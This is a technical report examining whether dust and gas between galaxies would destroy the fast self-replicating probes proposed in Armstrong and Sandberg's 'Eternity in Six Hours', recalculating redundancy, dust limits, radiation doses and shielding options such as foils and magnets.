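# Would dust destroy intergalactic probes? The collision objection to Armstrong and Sandberg's "Eternity in Six Hours"

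## The proposal to send self-replicating probes to every reachable galaxy

A self-replicating probe is an uncrewed spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination. The copies can travel on and do the same, so a civilisation that builds one probe could in principle fill a galaxy with little further effort. Much of the interest in the idea comes from the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that many alien civilisations exist and the lack of any sign of them. If probes are easy to send, an alien probe should have reached us long ago.

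Most studies of the question consider only one galaxy. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a single solar system holds enough material and energy to send probes to every galaxy that anything launched today could still reach, and that the launches would take only hours of the Sun's energy output. In *Silence in the sky*, Oxford University's announcement of the paper, Armstrong said that humanity could one day colonise the universe, and that aliens could have done so too, from millions of galaxies besides our own, which makes their absence harder to explain.

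The space between galaxies contains a little dust and gas, and the fastest of these probes would fly at 99% of the speed of light. At that speed, a dust grain of 1.46 × 10⁻¹² kg would hit with about 800 kilojoules, which Armstrong and Sandberg liken to a grenade blast. Such a grain is about a hundredth of a millimetre across if it is as dense as rock (own calculation). The objection is that a probe travelling billions of light years would meet such a grain, or that the steady stream of gas would destroy the probe first.

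Armstrong and Sandberg named intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency as the most vulnerable parts of their design. Some later writers are less cautious and treat the engineering problems as solved. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) credits Armstrong, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with showing that intergalactic colonisation is feasible and takes little energy, then discusses what the probes should do on arrival. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), which considers only the Milky Way, reasons that several civilisations with such probes should have saturated it.

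"Eternity in Six Hours" exists in two versions, a 35-page preprint dated 12 March 2013 and a 13-page article in *Acta Astronautica*. Readers who have compared the two report that the article condenses the preprint's eight-page section on the launch into one paragraph. The wording differs elsewhere too. In the preprint, Armstrong and Sandberg warn that ten times more large dust would make it problematic to get beyond the local group of galaxies. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), the same warning ends with "without shielding methods", which the preprint lacks. The design and figures below come from the preprint because it has the full launch calculations.

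### Exploratory engineering

Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, a term they take from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler. It means working out which machines known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build, even though nobody can build them now. They admit that one can show a device would work long before anyone can tell when, how or whether people will make it, so they rely on assumptions about its development.

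Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so on this assumption humans could plausibly develop self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence "over the next few millennia". The AI could be software, cells reprogrammed by synthetic biology, or modified animal brains. They also assume that people can automate any task they can perform, including building factories. If so, the size of a project is not an obstacle, given enough time and energy. Armstrong makes the same point in *How to Build a Dyson Swarm*, where he says that taking a planet apart is the same job as taking an asteroid apart, repeated many times.

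The proposal uses AI to run the mines and factories at home without human labor. Each replicator also carries AI, since nobody can steer a machine from a billion light years away. Oxford University described the requirement as advanced automation or basic artificial intelligence capable of self-replication, and nothing in the calculation requires a superintelligence.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) defends this kind of reasoning with some good historical cases. In 1903, for example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. The research group concedes that it picked successes and that including failures might weaken the case. It also points out that such work can show a plausible pathway, given enough resources, but not a date. Yet it summarises the 2013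 paper as saying that humanity could launch the project "within decades". Armstrong and Sandberg count those decades from the first automated mine on Mercury, and they allow millennia before that for developing the technology.

Armstrong and Sandberg claim that universal colonisation is possible, and that it would take few enough resources for a rich civilisation to do it as a side project. They do not predict that anyone will do it, and they deny that it is likely to happen in this exact way. Their claim holds if any design works, so showing that dust would destroy the particular probe in the paper does not refute it if a slower or better protected one would get through.

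### The replicator

The replicator is the self-copying payload that must reach the target galaxy and build more machines. The probe is the whole object that is launched, including the replicator and the rocket and fuel that slow it down.

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could copy itself without an endless regress of plans within plans. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes the simplest version, a box of 80 × 400 cells with a tail of coded instructions 150,000 cells long. The box follows the instructions to build a second box without a tail, then copies the tail without following its instructions and attaches the copy to the second box. A replicator in space needs far longer instructions because it has to make its parts from raw rock instead of finding them ready-made.

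Robert Freitas also sketched a starship, which is the source of the 500-ton upper bound. The ship weighs about 10 million tons fully fuelled and travels at 12% of light speed. Its replicating part, called SEED, weighs 443 tons. SEED lands on a moon of a giant planet and grows a factory that builds one new ship every 500 years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider these assumptions extremely conservative, and they may be, but Freitas argued that the ship was plausible without providing a blueprint. He had no parts list for SEED, so he estimated most of its ingredients from what the United States consumed in an average year between 1972 and 1976. Five hundred tons is a sensible figure for a heavy replicator, but not a proven upper limit.

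Armstrong and Sandberg's main model uses a 30-gram replicator, a mass they chose by looking at living things. An *E. coli* bacterium can copy itself and has a mass of only 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg. The smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making acorns. DNA stores about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, and one estimate put all the data in the human world at 2.4 × 10²¹ bits. A few grams should therefore hold the AI and the blueprints, leaving the rest for manipulator arms and tools.

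An acorn has soil, water and air to work with, whereas the replicator would have an asteroid. "Eternity in Six Hours" argues that roots can extract minerals from difficult places, that a centipede-like body could move about, and that the machine would have lasers and a knowledge of chemistry that plants lack. This makes a small replicator plausible, but nothing in the argument shows that it would weigh 30 grams rather than 3 or 300. The exact mass matters little for the energy budget, because the energy needed rises in proportion to it. It matters more for the risk of collision, because a bigger object also sweeps a wider path through the dust.

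### From Mercury to another galaxy

The project begins with a Dyson swarm, many separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun, built from material taken from Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, comes to 3.92 kg per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. This is more than the collectors need, since a thin film on struts would be enough.

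One square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface powers the first mines. A tenth of the energy goes into launching material off the planet, and the rest goes into processing it and into losses. Each batch of material becomes new solar collectors five years later, and these beam power back to speed up the mining. Growth is therefore exponential, and Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years. They say little about waste heat beyond a remark about cooling the core, and heat could well slow the dismantling. Even a thousandfold delay would add only about 31,000 years to a project whose flights last billions of years.

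Fixed launchers then fire the probes. These could be coilguns, which pull a projectile along a row of electromagnets, or lasers or particle beams, which push it from behind. Unlike a rocket, a probe launched this way doesn't have to carry the machinery and energy supply that accelerate it. A coilgun could in theory be close to 100% efficient, but Armstrong and Sandberg assume 50%.

After that the probe coasts. A mass m moving at speed v has a kinetic energy of (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is the Lorentz factor. γ is 1.15 at 50% of light speed, 1.67 at 80%, and 7.09 at 99%. Going from 80% to 99% therefore multiplies the probe's kinetic energy per kilogram about ninefold, and does the same to the energy, relative to the probe, of the dust in its way.

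Distance needs some care as well, because space expands while the probe is under way. Cosmologists use comoving distance, measured on a grid that expands with the universe and scaled to today's size. Galaxies stay roughly put on this grid. The expansion is speeding up, which sets a limit to how far a probe can ever get: 1.24 billion parsecs at 50% of light speed, 2.33 billion at 80% and 4.09 billion at 99%. (A parsec is 3.26 light years, so the longest of these is about 13 billion light years.)

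Nearly all of a probe's path lies in intergalactic space, which holds far less gas and dust than the space between stars within a galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that there may be too much of this material for a launch straight from the Sun, and suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Milky Way. Apart from this staging, probes would travel directly from one origin to every reachable galaxy, rather than spreading from star to star as colonists did in earlier models. Direct travel is practical because a distant galaxy takes no more energy to reach than a near one. By their account, the longer trip differs only in its duration and its greater risk of collision.

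The probe is heavy because it carries a rocket, which it unpacks near its target to brake. If m₁ is the mass of the replicator, m₀ the mass of the probe and w the effective exhaust speed, the relativistic rocket equation gives m₀ = m₁ · exp[(c/w) · artanh(v/c)]. The probe's mass grows exponentially as the exhaust gets slower. For a fission rocket, w is 3.97% of light speed, and stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light takes a 31-ton probe, about a million times the payload. Stopping it from 99% would take 2.9 × 10²⁷ kg, more than the mass of Jupiter. The paper therefore assigns each type of rocket a cruising speed from which it can feasibly brake.

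The fission figure depends heavily on the assumption that the rocket uses 90% of the available energy, which Armstrong and Sandberg call perhaps the least conservative of their choices. According to *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe’s Mass*, a forum post about the paper, halving the exhaust speed multiplies the fuel needed by about a million. However, the design leaves out magnetic sails, which would need much less fuel because they brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field.

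Once the replicator has stopped, it lands on an asteroid or planet, sets up solar collectors and starts copying itself. Its descendants build a new Dyson swarm and send slower probes to the other stars in the galaxy, reaching nearly all of them within two or three generations.

### The energy bill

The paper prices four versions of the fleet. The probe masses here are for the 30-gram replicator.

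| Braking rocket | Probe mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reachable | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 t | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 t | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

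The six hours in the title is the launch time for the fusion case, which needs the most energy of the four. A 15-ton probe at 80% of light speed has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion probes and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The swarm captures a third of that, and the launchers transfer half of the captured energy to the probes. At that rate, launching them all takes 21,600 seconds, or six hours, excluding the time needed to build the swarm and the flights themselves.

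Antimatter comes out cheaper than fusion in spite of the higher speed, because its exhaust is so fast that 5 kg will do. The bill does include making the antimatter, but working back from the totals, it takes production to be about as efficient as the launchers, which is generous. The version without a rocket relies on the expansion of the universe, which gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. That could only help for very distant targets. At a nearby galaxy such a probe would go straight through, so the 24 minutes are the price of firing that many objects and should not count as a complete plan. (The preprint also prints the energy of a single rocketless probe ten times too high; the total is right.)

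Armstrong and Sandberg note that aiming at clusters of galaxies, and spreading out from there, could cut the energy needed by a further factor of a hundred or a thousand. Their estimate already allows for collisions with dust. The slower fleets have two probes for every galaxy, while the fleets at 99% of light speed have forty, because most of the faster probes would hit something on the way.

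## How many copies must be launched for one to arrive

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that each galaxy requires forty launches at 99% of light speed and two at lower speeds. They assume that a heavy enough grain destroys the probe and that the probe repairs damage from anything lighter. They leave out shielding, so the only protection is to send more probes.

### The collision formula

The probe in this model survives an impact of up to 800 kilojoules, so the lightest dangerous grain has a mass of 800 kJ / ((γ − 1)c²), which is 1.46 × 10⁻¹² kg at 99% of light speed. Slower probes can survive heavier grains, up to 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ kg at 80% and 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kg at 50% (own calculation).

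A probe with cross-section A sweeps out a volume of dA on a journey of length d. If each cubic centimetre holds ρ dangerous grains on average, the probe can expect to meet dAρ of them. For grains scattered at random, the chance of meeting none is exp(−dAρ). The redundancy R, the number of probes to launch so that one is expected to arrive, is the inverse of that chance:

R = exp(dAρ)

For the farthest targets at 99% of light speed, the distance d is 4.09 billion parsecs. The preprint has "4.09 megaParsecs" here, which must be a slip for gigaparsecs, since its table of distances gives the larger figure. The cross-section is 1 cm², and the density of dangerous grains is 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ per cubic centimetre, or one grain in a cube about 15,000 km on a side, a little wider than the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg get R = 30.7 and round it up to forty. The printed inputs give 33.8, and a density of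 2.71 × 10⁻²⁸ would give 30.7, but the difference is too small to matter.

Armstrong and Sandberg say that forty launches "guarantee" an arrival, which is too strong. For galaxies at the very edge of the range, if each probe has a 1 in 30.7 chance of arriving, all forty fail about 27% of the time. Averaged over all galaxies in range, the fleet would miss about 9% of its targets, and cutting the failure rate at the edge to 1% would take about 140 probes per galaxy (own calculations). Colonists in neighbouring galaxies could probably fill most of the gaps later.

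### Where the dust figure comes from

Nobody has counted grains of this size between the galaxies. "Eternity in Six Hours" bases its dust density on an observation that Petric, Telis and colleagues published in 2006 in "A Direct Upper Limit on the Density of Cosmological Dust". They pointed the Chandra X-ray telescope at a quasar, the very bright core of a distant galaxy, for 25 hours. Dust deflects X-rays through small angles, so dust along the way would surround the quasar with a faint halo. They found no halo and concluded that intergalactic dust makes up less than two millionths of the critical density (the total density at which space is flat), assuming grains about a micrometre in radius.

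Armstrong and Sandberg cautiously treat this upper limit as the actual amount of dust. They convert it to a density of 10⁻³⁵ grams per cubic centimetre and spread it over grains from one micrometre to one centimetre. They take the size distribution from a standard model of interstellar dust, in which the number of grains falls with size as a power law with exponent −3.5. They think including such large grains probably overestimates the danger, because most models of interstellar dust include none larger than about one micrometre.

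The X-ray observation limits the mass of dust in grains of about a micrometre, but the grains that would destroy a probe at 99% of light speed have a radius of 5 to 7 micrometres, depending on their composition (own calculation). The number of these larger grains is therefore calculated from the power law. A grain's scattering power rises with the fourth power of its size, but larger grains also deflect X-rays through smaller angles, so their halo lies closer to the quasar, where the telescope's blur would hide much of it.

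The printed density doesn't seem to follow from these inputs. For a total dust density ρₘ, grain material of density s and radii between a₁ and a₂, the number of grains per cubic centimetre with a radius above a is close to

3ρₘ a^(−2.5) / (20πs(√a₂ − √a₁))

With the paper's dust density of 10⁻³⁵ g/cm³ and grain materials of 1 to 3 g/cm³, this gives 3.1 to 3.7 × 10⁻²⁹ dangerous grains per cubic centimetre, eight or nine times fewer than the paper's figure. R would then be about 1.5. Some of the gap comes from rounding, because two millionths of the critical density is nearer 1.9 × 10⁻³⁵ g/cm³. Even with that value, the paper's number of grains per cubic centimetre is four or five times too high (own calculations).

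A later revision of the dust limit happens to offset this error. Corrales and Paerels (2012), in *Cosmological X-ray Scattering from Intergalactic Dust*, reexamined the same quasar and found that the 2006 limit was too strict. The earlier analysis included low-energy X-rays, for which its formula can overstate the scattering by large grains about tenfold. At higher energies, dust at five times the old limit would have added only about 36 photons to a background of roughly 36,000. They relaxed the limit to 10⁻⁵ of the critical density. With that limit, the power law gives 2.9 to 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸ dangerous grains per cubic centimetre (own calculation), so the figure in "Eternity in Six Hours" is reasonable under the looser limit.

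How the mass is divided among grain sizes affects R more than the total mass does. If the power law ended at a tenth of a millimetre instead of a centimetre, the same mass would contain eleven times as many dangerous grains. If all the mass were in grains just heavy enough to destroy the probe, R would be around 10³⁷. If no grain were larger than a micrometre, one probe would be enough (own calculations).

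Other measurements of intergalactic dust help even less, because they rely on colour. Small grains block more blue light than red, so light passing through them reddens. Ménard and colleagues, in *Measuring the galaxy-mass and galaxy-dust correlations through magnification and reddening* (2009), found that quasars look slightly redder when their light passes within roughly ten million parsecs of a galaxy. This implies a dust density of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the critical density, a value that *Exploring the Impact of Systematic Bias in Type Ia Supernova Cosmology* (2025) still uses.

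The newest limit, from Peterson, Brout and colleagues' *Constraining Intergalactic Dust with Supernova Color Evolution* (2026), is looser. They used the colours of about 500 exploding stars from the deepest fields of the Dark Energy Survey. They could not distinguish the highest of the 2009 team's dust estimates from no dust, and could only tentatively rule out five times that amount. They expect the Roman Space Telescope, launched in August 2026, to do much better. But grains several micrometres across dim all visible colours about equally, so even a precise measurement of reddening would reveal little about these grains, which are the ones that threaten a probe.

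### What happens if there is more dust

R grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust raises R to the tenth power. The table gives R for the farthest targets at each speed, calculated for this report from the paper's formula and power law.

| Speed (share of light speed) | R with the paper's dust | R with 10 times the dust | R with 100 times the dust |
|---|---|---|---|
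| 50% | 1.05 | 1.6 | 130 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 22 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 99% | 31 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴⁸ |

At 99% of light speed, ten times as much dust would lengthen the rocketless launch from 24 minutes to about 840 million years, and the probes would together have nine times the mass of Mercury. A probe with a cross-section of 10 cm² would face the same problem in ordinary dust. A probe that could survive impacts of only 80 kilojoules would face a less severe version, with R at about 10¹⁰ (own calculations).

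The slower fleets need far fewer probes per galaxy, because they don't travel as far and because dangerous grains are about twenty times rarer at half the speed of light. Even with ten times as much dust, the 50% fleet would need only about two probes per galaxy. The 80% fleet would need 22, which would lengthen its launch from six hours to about three days.

These figures are based on today's dust density, which Armstrong and Sandberg use for the whole flight, but the dust thins as space expands. Once the universe has grown by a factor a, the dust is a³ times thinner and each stretch of comoving distance is a times longer, so the expected number of hits on that stretch falls by a factor of a². If galaxies add no new dust, the expected number of hits on the longest flight at 99% of light speed drops from 3.4 to 1.2, and R from 31 to about 3.5. With tenfold dust, R drops from 7 × 10¹⁴ to about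 240,000, and the rocketless launch would take around a hundred days instead of 840 million years (own calculations). Tenfold dust would still require many more launches, but it would no longer rule out the fastest fleet.

### Fitting a probe behind one square centimetre

The small cross-section is harder to defend. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that every probe packs into a cross-section of 1 cm² while it coasts and unfolds only to brake. A one-kilogram probe could do this as a rod a few metres long. But at that cross-section, 35 tons of uranium would make a rod 18 km long, and 15 tons of frozen fusion fuel would make one about 600 km long (own calculations).

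In his 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Sandberg noted that a thinner probe is safer only until it gets so long that grains start to hit it from the side. The fission rod is far longer than that. Matter between galaxies commonly drifts at a few hundred kilometres per second. At 300 km/s, a grain would move about 30 metres sideways while the rod went past at half the speed of light, so the rod would in effect sweep 3,000 times its frontal area. The best compromise would be a bar about 12 cm thick and 135 metres long, but by the paper's formula even that would take some 400 million launches per galaxy. If Mercury contains as much uranium as the paper estimates, there is enough to reach about 740 galaxies (own calculations).

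However, the paper applies the same limit of 800 kilojoules to a 35-ton bar as to a one-kilogram needle. If the bar could withstand ten times as much, about 19 launches per galaxy would be enough (own calculation). So the fission fleet may well work, but the paper's figure of two launches depends on a shape that nobody would build.

For the 500-ton replicator, Armstrong and Sandberg "arbitrarily" assume the same redundancy as for the 30-gram one. They accept that its cross-section would be larger, but argue that a bigger probe has more ways to shield itself. A 500-ton ball as dense as water has a frontal area of 76 square metres. On the longest flight at half the speed of light, it would meet about 37,000 grains, each hitting with more than 800 kilojoules (own calculation). The replicator could survive many such hits, but its launch times rely on protection that the rest of the calculation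 leaves out.

### How far a single probe gets

Armstrong and Sandberg concede that slightly more dust would require far more energy and material, though still an amount that is feasible over cosmic times. Their warning about ten times as much dust applies even to trips as short as leaving the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

Sandberg was more optimistic when MIRI asked him about this. He used the average distance a probe travels before it hits a dangerous grain, 1/(Aρ). At 99% of light speed this distance is 1,194 million parsecs, and it halves if the dust density doubles. He put the width of the local supercluster, the much larger collection of galaxies that contains the Local Group, at 33 million parsecs. A single probe could therefore have a reasonable chance of crossing it even if dust were 36 times denser than the paper assumes.

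Sandberg's answer fits the formula. With tenfold dust, a probe would still travel 119 million parsecs on average before a destructive collision, and the Local Group is a few million parsecs across. Crossing the whole supercluster would take 1.3 launches on average. Forty probes per target would be enough for galaxies up to 440 million parsecs away, of which there are about five million (own calculations). The paper's warning is therefore too pessimistic by its own arithmetic. Tenfold dust would instead put at risk the far larger number of distant galaxies that only the fastest probes can reach.

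Sandberg considered the matter unsettled. He gave MIRI a list of research that would help, ranked with stars, and the only item with three stars was a better understanding of large particles in interstellar and intergalactic space. He said much of the design depends on whether to shield the probes or just send many of them.

### Inside galaxies

Launching extra copies is a poor way to overcome the dust between stars. Sandberg told MIRI that densities within galaxies can be up to a few million times higher than outside, which cuts how far a single probe can get at 99% of light speed to about a thousand parsecs. Reaching a star 20,000 parsecs away, on the far side of the Milky Way, would then take e²⁰, or about 500 million, probes (own calculation). He said the number required soon swamps any local resources.

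Even a thousand parsecs may be optimistic. *Project Icarus* (Crawford, 2010) reviews what spacecraft and telescopes have found within 15 light years of the Sun and gives a dust density of 6.2 × 10⁻²⁴ kg per cubic metre. That is 600 million times the intergalactic figure in "Eternity in Six Hours". If the grains followed the same power law, a probe at 99% of light speed would get about two parsecs on average, not much farther than the nearest star (own calculation). The power law may not hold, though. Detectors on the Ulysses, Galileo and Cassini spacecraft recorded interstellar grains with an average mass of 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg. The heaviest were at least 10⁻¹³ kg and perhaps 10⁻¹² kg, just below the dangerous mass. The detectors caught too few large grains to show whether heavier ones are common, which a probe designer would need to know.

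Sandberg concluded that travel within the galaxy needs some shielding, and *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) later compared the limits that energy and collisions place on fast probes. Slowing down also helps, because at a tenth of the speed of light the lightest dangerous grain is about 1,200 times heavier than at 99%, and by the power law dangerous grains are 370 times rarer. A probe's reach would then be about 700 parsecs, even in dust as dense as Crawford reports (own calculations). Sandberg thought a slow pace could be acceptable for settling nearby stars if nobody else is racing for them.

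A slow start would also get probes out of the galaxy. Most of the Milky Way's dust lies in a thin disc, and its density falls off over about 400 light years above and below the middle. A probe could leave the disc slowly and stop at one of the staging points that Armstrong and Sandberg propose, a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy, where the fast launches would begin. At a tenth of the speed of light, a trip of 3,000 parsecs takes about 100,000 years, a trivial delay for a flight of billions of years. Building the launchers there is the harder problem. "Eternity in Six Hours" bases its energy budget on a swarm of collectors around the Sun and material from Mercury, and does not explain what would replace them so far from the disc, where stars are sparse.

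## What dust and gas do to a fast probe, and what shielding can do

Launching more copies helps against heavy grains, because some probes may never hit one, but it doesn't help against gas. Sandberg compares a grain impact to an explosion and the gas to a high-energy proton beam. Every probe on the same route passes through the same gas, so if it can destroy one probe, it will destroy all forty. The fleet therefore needs some shielding or repair before the redundancy calculation applies.

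### The trip to the nearest star

Much of the detailed physics comes from Breakthrough Starshot, a programme that set out to send gram-sized craft to Alpha Centauri at 20% of the speed of light. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The Interaction of Relativistic Spacecrafts with the Interstellar Medium*, calculated what gas and dust would do to such a craft at 5% to 50% of light speed. For gas, they calculated how much energy each kind of atom loses per nanometre of quartz or graphite. A heavy atom leaves a permanent track if this loss exceeds a threshold, which is more than three times higher in graphite than in quartz. For dust, they assumed that half of a grain's kinetic energy heats the target, and calculated how much material that heat would vaporise.

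At 20% of light speed, dust erodes about 0.5 mm of quartz or 0.7 mm of graphite by the time the craft has swept up 3 × 10¹⁷ hydrogen atoms per square centimetre and the dust that normally accompanies them. The route to Alpha Centauri may hold three times as much gas and dust. Gas alone barely damages graphite, and it damages quartz to a depth of about 0.1 mm only after the craft has swept up several times more gas. A graphite shield 1 to 3 mm thick should therefore be enough for this trip.

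The risk from large grains is harder to assess. A grain with a radius of 15 micrometres would destroy a one-gram craft. Using a standard model of interstellar dust, Hoang and colleagues put the chance of hitting one on the way at about 10⁻⁵⁰. Using measured rates of interstellar particles, they got 8 × 10⁻⁸ for grains above 10 micrometres. Both probabilities are very low, but they differ by more than forty orders of magnitude, so the standard model is a poor guide to the most dangerous grains.

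Centauri Dreams' *Dust and Fast Missions* (2010), a post on a website about interstellar flight, reports that some scientists, including Jean Schneider of the Paris Observatory, think dust could stop any probe at 10% of light speed or more. Schneider's example was a 100-micrometre grain at 30% of light speed. If that is its diameter, a rocky grain would hit with about 7 megajoules (own calculation). Centauri Dreams' *Collisions in the Interstellar Medium* (2012) reports Ian Crawford's estimate that steady erosion over six light years at 10% of light speed would remove about 5 kg of shield per square metre, or only about 2 mm of graphite. The two estimates don't conflict, since a shield thick enough to withstand erosion can still fail against one large grain.

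### A grain at 99% of light speed

These results do not apply directly to the fastest intergalactic probes. At 20% of light speed, heavy nuclei stop within a millimetre of the surface, so a grain's energy is released in one place, but at 99% the nuclei penetrate much further. No laboratory can fire a dust grain at near that speed, so what follows is based on how single particles behave.

The lightest grain that "Eternity in Six Hours" counts as dangerous carries 800 kilojoules. If its nuclei behave independently, they deposit only about 4 kilojoules in the first centimetre of graphite, as much as a gram of TNT releases. That could vaporise a channel up to 2 mm wide. The nuclei then break up, and Sandberg notes that the debris initially spreads in a cone with an angle of roughly 1/γ, or 8 degrees at this speed. In a needle with a cross-section of 1 cm², much of the debris would leave through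 the sides within several centimetres. The probe might absorb only tens of kilojoules in all (own calculations).

The 800-kilojoule limit is probably too strict for a thin probe at this speed. If only a twentieth of the energy stayed inside, a grain would have to be twenty times heavier to be dangerous, and the redundancy needed for the farthest targets would drop from 31 to about 1.3 (own calculation). A grain could still ruin a vital part by cutting a narrow channel through it, so the probe would need spare parts spread along its length.

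Smaller grains erode the probe gradually. Under the looser dust limit from the X-ray work, and allowing for cosmic expansion, they would deliver about 2 megajoules per square centimetre over the longest trip. That is enough to vaporise 33 grams of diamond if none of the energy escapes (own calculation). A one-kilogram probe could lose that much from its front and survive, but a bare 30-gram replicator could not.

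### The proton beam

Ordinary matter averages about one proton per four cubic metres across the universe, some 2.4 million times less than the interstellar gas density that Sandberg uses. But the intergalactic trip is so long that each square centimetre of the probe's front hits around 10²¹ protons, at least a thousand times as many as on the way to Alpha Centauri. At 99% of light speed, these protons carry about 8 × 10¹¹ joules per square centimetre, equal to 190 tons of TNT. This estimate allows for the gas thinning and the probe slowing as space expands (own calculations).

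However, the beam hardly warms the probe, because its energy is spread over billions of years. At the start it delivers about half a watt per square metre, which would keep the front near 50 kelvin (own calculation). Even inside a galaxy, a long, thin probe can radiate the heat away. By Sandberg's calculation, a one-metre cube in interstellar gas reaches iron's melting point at γ = 12, while a cylinder one metre long with a front of 1 cm² reaches it only at γ = 96. The fastest probes in "Eternity in Six Hours" have γ = 7.

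The radiation is much worse than the heat. At the start of the flight, unshielded material would absorb about 500 grays a year by the probe's own clock, roughly a hundred times a fatal dose for a human. Radiation-hardened chips would fail within a few decades. Over the whole trip, each gram would absorb about 5,000 times the energy it takes to break every chemical bond in a gram of diamond. The solid itself could survive, because most of this energy turns into heat and the protons would break only about one carbon nucleus in 3,600 (own calculations). But fine machinery and stored data would need constant repair.

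"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that the probe repairs lesser damage, and biology offers some support for that. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can keep growing at 60 grays an hour, about a thousand times the rate in intergalactic space. But it does so with food, water and warmth, and a probe would have to bring its own supplies. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* suggests carrying spare material and a small factory to remake broken parts, which seems sensible because the replicator must be able to build things anyway. For power it proposes the slow decay of uranium, backed by a mostly dormant reactor. A hundred grams of uranium would yield about 10 microwatts from decay, twenty times the power that the beam deposits in an unshielded 30-gram replicator (own calculation). That is little power for a factory, so repairs would have to be very slow or use the reactor.

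Inside the Milky Way, repair alone could not keep up with the damage at this speed, because the dose rate in ordinary interstellar gas would be over 2,000 times what the bacterium tolerates while growing. A launch from the Sun straight out of the disc would add only about a fifth to the total dose, but the probe would receive that extra dose within centuries instead of billions of years (own calculations). This is another reason to start the fast flights from outside the galaxy.

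### How much armour stops the gas

A probe travelling at 99% of light speed would need about 3 kg of graphite per square centimetre of frontal area to stop incoming protons completely (own calculation). Shielding one square centimetre would take more mass than the whole one-kilogram probe, and over half the mass of the five-kilogram antimatter probe. Armstrong and Sandberg do not set aside any mass for such a shield.

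A needle-shaped probe can protect its payload without stopping the protons. A fast proton travels on average about 40 cm through graphite before it strikes a nucleus, and most of the debris then flies out through the needle's sides. A 600-gram graphite rod 2.7 metres long would let only about one proton in a thousand reach the payload behind it without a collision (own calculation). The one-kilogram probe could carry a rod of this mass. The antimatter probe could put its payload at the back and use part of the rocket as a shield, provided the engine and fuel store can survive the beam.

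The slower fleets are easier to shield. About 15 cm of water stops the protons at half the speed of light, and less than two metres stops them at 80% (own calculation), which is little for probes weighing 15 or 35 tons. But the stopped gas stays in the shield, where hydrogen and helium can form bubbles and blister the material. Over the longest trip at half the speed of light, no more than a couple of milligrams of gas would build up per square centimetre (own calculation), so a replaceable outer layer should be enough.

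*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe*, a post by a non-physicist, allows 10 to 50 tons of shielding and other systems for a one-ton payload at 90% of light speed, preferably with a front smaller than a square metre. Spread over a full square metre, that is two to ten times the graphite needed to stop protons at that speed (own calculation), so the allowance looks generous for gas. The post also raises concerns about starlight, which shifts to shorter wavelengths for a fast probe. This is a smaller problem, because even at 99% of light speed visible light from straight ahead becomes ultraviolet, which the outer surface absorbs.

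### Foils, magnets and clouds

Another option, which Hoang and colleagues credit to Jim Early, is to fly a thin foil ahead of the craft so that dust grains hit it and blow apart before they reach the craft. At 99% of light speed this could work very well. A graphite foil one micrometre thick would give a grain hundreds of times the energy needed to break all its bonds. The resulting plasma would expand so fast that a probe with a 1 cm² front, flying 500 metres behind the foil, would catch only about a hundredth of it (own calculations).

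The probe could then survive grains a hundred times heavier than before. Even with ten times the assumed dust, about two launches per galaxy would be enough for the farthest targets, instead of 7 × 10¹⁴. Because grains can drift sideways at 300 km/s, the foil would have to be about 15 cm wide to cover the probe, but it would weigh only 40 milligrams. During the trip, a few hundred grains larger than a micrometre would pierce each square centimetre of the foil, leaving most of it intact (own calculations). Centauri Dreams quotes a similar result from *The Starflight Handbook*, in which a light sail 16 nanometres thick would lose only 1/500 of its area over ten light years at 20% of light speed.

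Calculations for a foil are promising, but nobody seems to have worked out how to hold one in place for billions of years on an intergalactic probe. Dust could also hit a boom 500 metres long, and a free-flying foil would need some way to steer.

Magnets can deflect charged particles. A field of 1 tesla, one metre deep, would bend the path of a proton at 99% of light speed by 2.6 degrees, enough to miss a needle one centimetre wide that follows a quarter of a metre behind (own calculation). *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* notes that magnets do not deflect neutral atoms such as hydrogen, and so adds lasers to ionise them. Neutral atoms are a problem within galaxies, but between galaxies ultraviolet light has already ionised nearly all the hydrogen, so a magnet could work there without lasers. The magnet would have to keep running, or restart after failures, for the whole flight.

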